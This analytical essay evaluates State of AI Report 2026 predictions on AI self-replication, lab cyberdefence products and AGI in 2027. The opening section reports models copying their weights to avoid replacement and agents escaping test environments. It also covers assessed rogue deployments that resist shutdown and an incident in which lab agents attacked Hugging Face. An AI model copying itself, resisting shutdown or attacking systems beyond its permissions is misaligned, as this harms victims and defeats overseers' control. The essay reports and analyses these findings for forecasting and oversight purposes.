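Palisade told its agents to replicate. The evidence on whether agents would do so without being told comes from artificial situations. Air and colleagues cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues (2024) in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning of plans to replace them. In tests that a different Zhang and colleagues ran in 2025, over half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a harsher version, in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down the services the agent must maintain. These pressures resemble real work, since companies do ask agents to keep services running, but the researchers designed the scenarios to make copying useful.

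For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave evaluators access to their best internal models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected agents to become considerably better at surviving a shutdown within months. A rogue deployment could stay on the lab's own computers, so it would not necessarily fulfil the prediction.

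The Hugging Face incident has since made the first step look easier. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. Customers' agents run with more safeguards. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, running a model with the instructions and harness from a commercial product could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But customers run far more agents than OpenAI's testers do, and many use open-weight models, which their developers cannot supervise.

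Anthropic and OpenAI now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic has removed it from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't affect whether the company can release a model. Both changes reduce the pressure on labs to test for self-replication and publish the results.

### What silence would mean

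If October 2027 arrives without news of either event, readers will be tempted to conclude that neither happened. How far they should believe this depends on how likely the news would have been to come out:

Chance that it happened, given silence = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance, judged beforehand, that the event happened, and d is the chance that the public would know by the time of grading if it had. For example, if p is 10% for an AI-led theft of weights and d is 90%, the absence of any reported theft would lower the estimate to about 1%. If d is only 40%, the estimate would fall to about 6%, and readers would have learned little.

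The lower figure for d is more realistic because several people have to act before a theft becomes news. First, somebody has to notice the theft and understand it. An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May 2026, and an alert on 27 June led staff to the improvised message board. They decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

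Next, the victim has to establish who or what was responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the model was one of its own, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

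The lab then has to disclose the theft. In early 2023 a hacker entered an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details about its technology. The company told its staff that April but did not tell the public, who learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. That delay was longer than the period these predictions cover. Axios also reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own reasons to speak, but when weights are stolen from a lab, the lab may be the only party that knows.

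Companies that disclose voluntarily can still leave out important information. OpenAI did not say in its long report how many agents had taken part, and the figure of 700 came from the outside review, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The review took place because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR also let companies withdraw from its risk assessment without public notice.

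Copying by an agent could be even harder to detect. A copied program looks like ordinary software, and the bill for its model may go to an account that nobody checks. Anyone who finds an unauthorised copy will normally shut it down immediately and may not record whether the original had already stopped. A criminal worm would be easier to document because it would have many victims and security companies compete to publish such discoveries.

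If nothing is reported publicly, the State of AI Report would probably grade the prediction as a miss. It did so with a 2022 prediction that DeepMind would train a certain kind of large model. The scorecard's explanation was "No publicly disclosed research along these lines", though DeepMind might have trained one privately. Several misses from the first list are explained only as "Did not happen", while in some of the 2026 entries the authors write more carefully that they had not established an event by publication. The careful wording would be much better here. A miss is a fair result for a forecaster who promised something checkable, but it would be poor evidence that the labs' security had held.

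The Cathedral intrusion, which became public in the month the predictions came out, could complicate grading because the authors might cite it as coming close to the threshold. That would be too generous, since the agents did not take even part of a model.

The prediction has about a 4% chance of coming fully true, given a 10% chance of an AI-led theft and a 40% chance that it would become public in time. A documented case of a deployed agent copying itself is more likely, perhaps one in five if copying the program and its memory is enough, and one in ten if the agent must copy the weights too. The agent would most likely be a criminal's, built on an open-weight model. The model's developer would have no access key to cancel, and the agent could copy the weights along with itself.

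## Cyberdefence products from US AI labs

The most likely of the nine predictions to earn a full hit is that US AI labs will "officially launch frontier cyberdefense products to help others counter threats from frontier AI." Anthropic and OpenAI had both launched offerings that fit most of this description before the list was published on 8 October 2026, so the grade depends mainly on how Benaich's team treats earlier launches and products that only approved customers can use.

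### The requests that the safeguards blocked

Benaich bases the prediction on the difficulty Hugging Face had in July 2026 investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The intruders had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted to use AI agents to work out what had happened, which credentials the intruders had touched and which actions were decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first sent this material, which included real attack commands and malicious code, to frontier models through commercial services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes them as American.

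The company then used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The agents took hours to finish an analysis that would usually take days, and none of the attackers' data or the credentials in the log left the company.

Benaich writes of the predicted products, "I don't see any other way around this," but Hugging Face had just found another way. It advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. A more permissive service from a US lab would fix the refusals, but the customer would still have to send its secrets to an outside company. In this case that company might have been OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

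US labs already had schemes for this problem. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published two months before the intrusion, describes a scheme that offered vetted defenders fewer refusals on work such as malware analysis. Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program for organisations whose legitimate work set off its safeguards. Hugging Face did not say whether it had applied to either. It may have lacked approval rather than a suitable service.

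### What the labs had launched

Anthropic released Claude Code Security in February 2026 to scan source code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches. It was a limited research preview for business customers, and open-source maintainers could apply for access, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Launches “Claude Code Security”* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced on 30 April that the product had been renamed Claude Security and was open to all Enterprise customers. They could start a scan from Claude's ordinary menu.

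Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's strongest generally available model. CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* points out that the product did not use the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model could match or surpass elite human experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

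OpenAI had been preparing since at least December 2025, when it reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its models' success in hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. By May 2026 it was offering defenders several levels of access under the name Daybreak. According to CyberScoop, access is restricted because a model that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. The most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was at first a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* that a full release followed in June.

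After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier covers incident response and malware analysis, and provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the automated screening that blocks many security requests. Daybreak Red provides specialised models for riskier work, such as testing whether an attack on a flaw succeeds. A day later, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that both tiers were available through Amazon's cloud.

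By early September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI markets the combination of models, tools and partners as a "governed cyber defense stack".

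Google had been selling AI-assisted defence for longer. In May 2024 it announced Google Threat Intelligence, a subscription service that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to analyse malware. In April 2025 it gave selected organisations an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1. That October it presented CodeMender, a research agent that repairs vulnerable code.

OpenAI's main launch since the list appeared is GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Staying within those limits matters after the attack on Hugging Face. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, identifies the underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, then a frontier model. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers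 could use it at first.

| Date | Launch | Product or programme | Who could use it | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google Threat Intelligence | Product | Subscribers | Gemini 1.5 Pro, among Google's best at the time |
| April 2025 | Sec-Gemini v1 | Experimental programme | Selected organisations | A specialised Gemini model |
| April 2026 | Project Glasswing | Limited programme | Selected partners | Mythos Preview, above Anthropic's public models |
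| 30 April 2026 | Claude Security | Product in public beta | All Enterprise customers | Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best public model |
| 7 May 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Limited preview | Approved defenders of critical infrastructure | A more permissive version of a frontier model |
| 10 August 2026 | Daybreak Blue | Product with an approval step | Approved people and organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model |
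| 10 August 2026 | Daybreak Red | Product with an approval step | Approved users doing riskier work | GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Product, limited at first | A small number of approved customers | Built on GPT-6 Astra |

Among the 2026 launches, the models with the strongest or least restricted hacking abilities went to the fewest customers. OpenAI applied the same policy to its general models. It released Astra in September without giving every user the model's full cybersecurity abilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

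### How the wording affects the grade

A public announcement with a name, a date and a way to obtain the service should be enough to meet the "officially launch" condition, and a public beta meets that standard. Project Glasswing does not, because other companies could not simply buy access to Mythos Preview.

The word "products" is more open to dispute because customers need approval to use Daybreak. OpenAI calls Daybreak a program in some places, but it filed both the Amazon launch and GPT-6 Cyber under "Product". Its developer page lists *Daybreak Blue* as a model that customers pay to use once they have separate approval. Daybreak Blue should still count as a product, just as prescription medicines do even though pharmacists check who buys them.

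Because the prediction says "labs", at least two must launch products themselves. Many security firms now sell tools built on the labs' models. OpenAI lists CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks among the partners in its *Daybreak Defense Network*, and Anthropic has similar arrangements. The security firms' tools may reach more defenders than Daybreak does, but a tool launched by CrowdStrike would not count because CrowdStrike is not an AI lab.

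Claude Security should count as "frontier" even though Anthropic kept a stronger model back, because Opus 4.7 was among the most capable models of its time. Google's 2024 service fits the prediction less well, since it was built for ordinary malware and predates the threat described.

On this reading, the prediction had come true by 10 August 2026 at the latest, two months before publication, when Daybreak Blue joined Claude Security.

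### A prediction that was already true

Benaich's team has not said whether the launches have to be new, but its precedents mostly suggest they do. The team treated gpt-oss's early release as a reason not to count it, and refused to count scheduled UN debates like the one already held. The main exception is the AI-generated song, for which the team marked its prediction correct.

The prediction has about a 95% chance of a full hit. If only launches after 8 October count, OpenAI already qualifies with GPT-6 Cyber, and one other US lab would need to launch a new product before the next report. If no second lab qualified, the right grade would be a partial, but that is improbable. OpenAI alone released three generations of cybersecurity models between May and November 2026, and the graders accepted Poolside and Reflection as evidence about major labs, so many companies are eligible.

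A forecast this safe tells readers very little. Information theory measures how much somebody learns from an event by how improbable it seemed beforehand:

Information in bits = −log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the reader gave the event. News of an event with a 95% chance carries 0.07 bits, while news of one with a 20% chance carries 2.3 bits, about thirty times as much. The State of AI Report's hit rate counts both equally. If the new list earns two full hits and this prediction is one of them, leaving it out would cut the strict rate from two in nine (22%) to one in eight (12.5%).

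The State of AI Report says it prefers predictions that are "wrong in an informative way". This one could hardly be wrong, because the labs will keep releasing new versions of their existing products.

Some caution is reasonable, because outsiders have mistaken hard predictions for easy ones before, as *The Year AI Went Industrial* did with the prediction about shopping by agents. But when Benaich made that prediction, no retailer had reported reaching the 5% threshold, whereas Claude Security and Daybreak were already in use before this one.

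### Whether ordinary defenders can get them

The best defence of the prediction is that Benaich cares about more than announcements. In his essay, he wants developers to make defensive abilities "reliably available to customers protecting real systems". A product that refuses legitimate work, or takes weeks to approve a customer, would not have helped Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

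In an internal OpenAI test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. The tier OpenAI recommends for most defenders was therefore almost no help with the most sensitive work. But the test covered tasks such as developing attacks and bypassing logins, not reading the log of a past attack. OpenAI published no comparable figure for incident response, which is what Hugging Face needed.

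Claude Security would not have answered those requests either, because it looks for flaws in code before anyone exploits them. It might have helped earlier, because the intruders got in through two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, the kind of flaw a code scanner is supposed to find.

Approval can take longer than an attack. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, so a defender who applied for access on the Monday would already have been late. OpenAI guarantees neither access to a model nor a particular timeline, according to its form for subsidised access, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Large companies can get approval in advance, but small ones may not know that they need it. Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, while the United States has about 50,000 community water systems alone.

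OpenAI is partly addressing this in two ways. It is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, to train and assist an initial group of defenders. Its commercial partners can also run the models for customers, so a small utility gets the results without having to run them itself. Such services could eventually matter more to small organisations than direct access to the models.

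Even approved customers can lose access because of decisions by the US government or the AI lab. In June 2026 a US export directive barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both for everyone until 1 July to comply. A defender running GLM-5.2 on its own servers would have kept access to its model.

A better prediction would have been that a company with no prior approval will be able to buy help from a US frontier model on the day of an attack, and that the model will analyse the evidence without refusing. Independent testers could check this by submitting a log like Hugging Face's to each lab's paid service and counting the refusals. This prediction has perhaps a one in three chance of coming true by October 2027, because the labs have so far tightened access to their models' strongest hacking abilities as those abilities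 have grown.

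## AGI in 2027

The last of the nine predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person, and about as well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but nobody called it general because it could only play chess. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles each one. Both improve gradually, so where AGI begins is a matter of choice, though most people put it around human ability.

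The prediction gives a year for AGI, but neither the event nor the threshold that the report promises for every prediction. State of AI Report had never before predicted the arrival of AGI itself. Five earlier predictions on the scorecard mentioned AGI, but only as a label for a company or a field. One of them, from 2022, said that a technology giant would invest over $1 billion in "an AGI or open source AI company". The report could mark that prediction correct without defining AGI when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI.

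### The authors' own definition

In *2025年人工智能现状报告*, a Chinese website's copy of the 2025 State of AI Report deck, Benaich, Norman and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that AGI has no agreed definition. They used the term for machines that could match "the full range of human cognitive ability across all economically valuable tasks". The new prediction doesn't refer to this definition.

The 2025 wording could still serve as a criterion, but the word "all" makes it very demanding. If people remained better at even one valuable kind of mental work, AGI would not have arrived. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's review of definitions, requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". A system that beat everybody at 80% of such work would meet OpenAI's definition but not that of Benaich's team. Neither definition specifies which people to compare the system with or how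 much it may cost to run.

The only reason that the State of AI Report's web page gives for expecting AGI in 2027, as Lee reports, is that AI is progressing so fast. But we can't work out when AGI will arrive from the speed of progress unless we also know how much more progress it requires. Lee accepts that Benaich has plenty of evidence of speed, such as the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rose from about $30 billion to $105 billion in under a year. Nothing connects those figures to AGI. Benaich describes the abilities of frontier models as "spiky" and says they can get worse from one generation to the next. He expects many of the weaknesses to disappear, but doesn't say when.

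The omission is surprising because the authors are careful elsewhere. PyTorchKR noticed that nearly every figure on the report's web pages comes with a warning about what it does not measure, such as a note that a partial score is not a rate of completed tasks.

### What models could do by December 2026

The best evidence that AGI is close comes from mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and two nearly simultaneous proofs that separated major classes of algebraic problems. A 16-year-old was using AI on her laptop to solve combinatorics problems. People still chose the problems, suggested the first strategies and worked out what the answers meant.

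The best evidence against AGI in 2027 comes from ordinary office work. Epoch AI published Hong's test of six models the same month, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. But the models struggled to pick out the most important findings, and they rated their own output above better work by people.

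Epoch's test is small, and a model working from a written request might not know exactly what the graders wanted. Still, new employees have the same problem and usually learn. The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark results also suggests that benchmarks miss much of what employers pay for.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why such uneven results make the definition of AGI important. People disagree about whether AGI must match humans or exceed them, and at most tasks or all of them. If AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met all these definitions at about the same time. Instead, models can prove famous conjectures before they can write a report that satisfies Epoch.

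### The same evidence under different definitions

By the loosest definitions, AGI had already arrived when the prediction was made. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, summarises an article in *Nature* by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that machines have reached human-level intelligence by any reasonable criteria. They define general intelligence as breadth and depth, not perfection, and point out that no individual human would qualify if AGI had to match the best specialist in every field. The Epoch results would do little to weaken their argument, since most people would fail those tasks too.

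When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or named a test. Both also sell products that benefit from the announcement. This supports Musser's claim that month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that the meaning of AGI "has slipped".

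Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. In November he gave it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Meeting this definition depends on whether AI still fails at things most people can do, such as learning a new job from experience. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis barely matters here, because a typical person can't prove it.

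One relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment and discover the goal without written instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The score measures how efficiently an agent completes the levels compared with people, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra failed more than a third of them. A grader would have to decide whether the software that preserves reasoning is part of the agent. It reasonably is, since customers buy the whole system, so Legg's minimal AGI may already be close.

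Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, sets a higher standard and gives a later date. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he expects AGI in two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Even two years runs well into 2028. His proposed "Einstein test" would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The November proofs are impressive but don't pass such a test, because earlier mathematicians had already stated the conjectures. If Hassabis is right about the date and the authors adopt his definition, "AGI 2027" will fail.

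The strictest of these definitions comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and successful forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. As Lee describes it, AI must outperform the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. A model that falls short of Epoch's ordinary standard does not outperform the top 10% of experts, so the quality condition is clearly not met. The cost condition is less of an obstacle. Benaich cites Epoch's estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost of using AI for a piece of work would fall from forty times the cost of a person to five times in about ten months.

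LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050. Together, the two answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%).

The panel was probably too pessimistic. In the same survey, it predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would achieve 80% reliability on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found the same bias across 18 months of forecasts. The most accomplished general forecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would take six months, it generally took between six and 18.

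Definitions do not explain all the disagreement either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes an older survey that asked thousands of AI researchers when AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people. That is a stricter definition than LEAP's 90% of non-physical work, yet the median date was 2047, three years earlier than LEAP's.

The AI Futures Project forecasts something narrower than AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an "automated coder" as AI so useful that the leading lab would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No lab has had to make that choice, so the definition is hard to test directly, but it does allow a calculation. Their preferred method uses the "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

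Time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes engineers twice as fast today, an automated coder requires making them nine times as fast, and the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubles every six months. Reaching an automated coder would then take 6 × log₂(8 ÷ 1) = 18 months. If it required making engineers seventeen times as fast, it would take only six months longer. Because progress is exponential, the exact requirement matters less over a decade, but six months is half the period in which Benaich's team expects AGI.

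Lee reports that in April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, they moved these dates slightly earlier. Even a perfect automated coder could be poor at law or teaching, so its arrival in 2027 would not settle whether the prediction is correct.

| Definition | What AI has to do | Met by December 2026? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
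| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Show breadth and depth without being perfect | Yes, in their view | Already here |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do the mental tasks people can typically do | Arguable | 65% before 2028 |
| The 2025 deck | Match people across all economically valuable tasks | No | 2027, if the authors still use it |
| Hassabis | Cover the broad range of human cognition | No | Two to three years |
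| LEAP | Beat top experts at 90% of non-physical work, within a cost limit | No | Median 2050 |
| Automated coder | Be worth more to a lab than its software engineers | Not clearly, and it is not AGI | Mid-2028 or mid-2030, now slightly earlier |

A score could replace the yes-or-no verdict. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into ten abilities, such as general knowledge and reading and writing, and gives each a weight of 10%. AI systems of October 2025 scored about 50%. A model that was perfect at nine abilities but could not form lasting memories would score 90%, which shows how near it was to AGI and what was missing. Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme has five levels and classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", so a forecast that uses such a scale is unclear unless it names the level.

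### For and against leaving it undefined

Lee objects that nobody can grade the prediction. A year from now, some people will say that AGI is here and others that it is far away, and neither group will be able to prove the other wrong. Investors, regulators and people choosing careers all pay attention to dates for AGI, and each can take this one to mean something different. Lee argues that readers will learn nothing from "AGI 2027", whether it comes true or not, whereas they did learn from the missed prediction about shopping by agents. Because that prediction set a 5% threshold, they could tell from its failure that agents were making purchases but not yet on a large scale.

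He also sets out a defense of the report. The answer depends largely on the definition, since AGI is decades away under a strict one and already here under a loose one. Because there is no agreed definition, leaving the term open may be more honest than picking the version that suits the forecast. The prediction may also be closer to a declaration for the report's tenth edition than to a serious measurement, in which case scoring it would be inappropriate.

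The first reply is true but supports the objection. If the definition decides the answer, readers don't know what has been predicted until they know the definition. The State of AI Report 2026 published the declaration on a list that it promises to grade. Leaving out the definition postpones the choice of one until October 2027, when it will be clear which definition gives the better grade.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, forecasts in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that does not require them to agree on what AGI is. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an excellent book and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. At the end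 of 2025, Marcus judged that the best system had managed at most four of the tasks, and perhaps none.

The scenario *AI 2027* makes its forecast about the same year checkable in a different way. It gives specific numbers, so its error can be measured, which isn't possible for "AGI 2027". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on those numbers was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to roughly 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from around August 2027 to around December 2028, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to cause some delay.

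### Which grade the authors could defend

For a full hit, the State of AI Report would have to name a definition of AGI and show that AI first met it after the prediction was made. The views of Huang, Brockman and the *Nature* article can't help show this, because all of them place AGI before 8 October 2026. The rule that excluded gpt-oss should apply here too. A lab's announcement in 2027 that it had built AGI should not be enough either, unless the lab published a test that others could repeat.

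The prediction could be graded a partial even if AGI has not arrived, because the report's definition of a partial includes a threshold that the world approached but did not cross, and AI will almost certainly be closer to any threshold in October 2027 than it is now. But by that reasoning, any prediction of AGI would earn half credit in any year of progress. The scorecard has given half credit to a vague prediction before. The State of AI Report 2018 predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives. That prediction had at least broadly come true, and it was graded a partial with the explanation "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

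The State of AI Report could also argue for a grade of "partial" in October 2027 because there would still be time before the deadline. If Legg's 65% is spread evenly from 25 November 2026 to the end of 2027, the 84 of 401 days that fall after 8 October account for about 14 percentage points, which leaves a chance of about 51% for an October deadline. It would be better to grade the prediction in October and openly correct the grade if AGI arrives by December.

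If people are still clearly better at some valuable kind of mental work, a miss is the easiest grade to defend, because it follows from the report's own definition of AGI. AI has perhaps a 15% chance of meeting that definition by the end of 2027. This is well below Legg's estimate for minimal AGI because the definition covers all economically valuable tasks, and Epoch's test found failures even in a single office.

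The State of AI Report could also decline to grade the prediction and explain that it had not set a test. The scorecard has no category for this, but the verdict would be accurate and would leave eight predictions in the hit rate. A partial is still the most likely outcome, given how the report graded its 2025 list.

The State of AI Report published resolution criteria for its 2025 predictions partway through the year. It could do the same for this one by restating the 2025 definition and adding a test. For example, several employers could repeat Epoch's experiment on their own work, and a model would have to meet the staff standard on nearly every task. Publishing the test early would reduce suspicion that it was chosen to fit the result.
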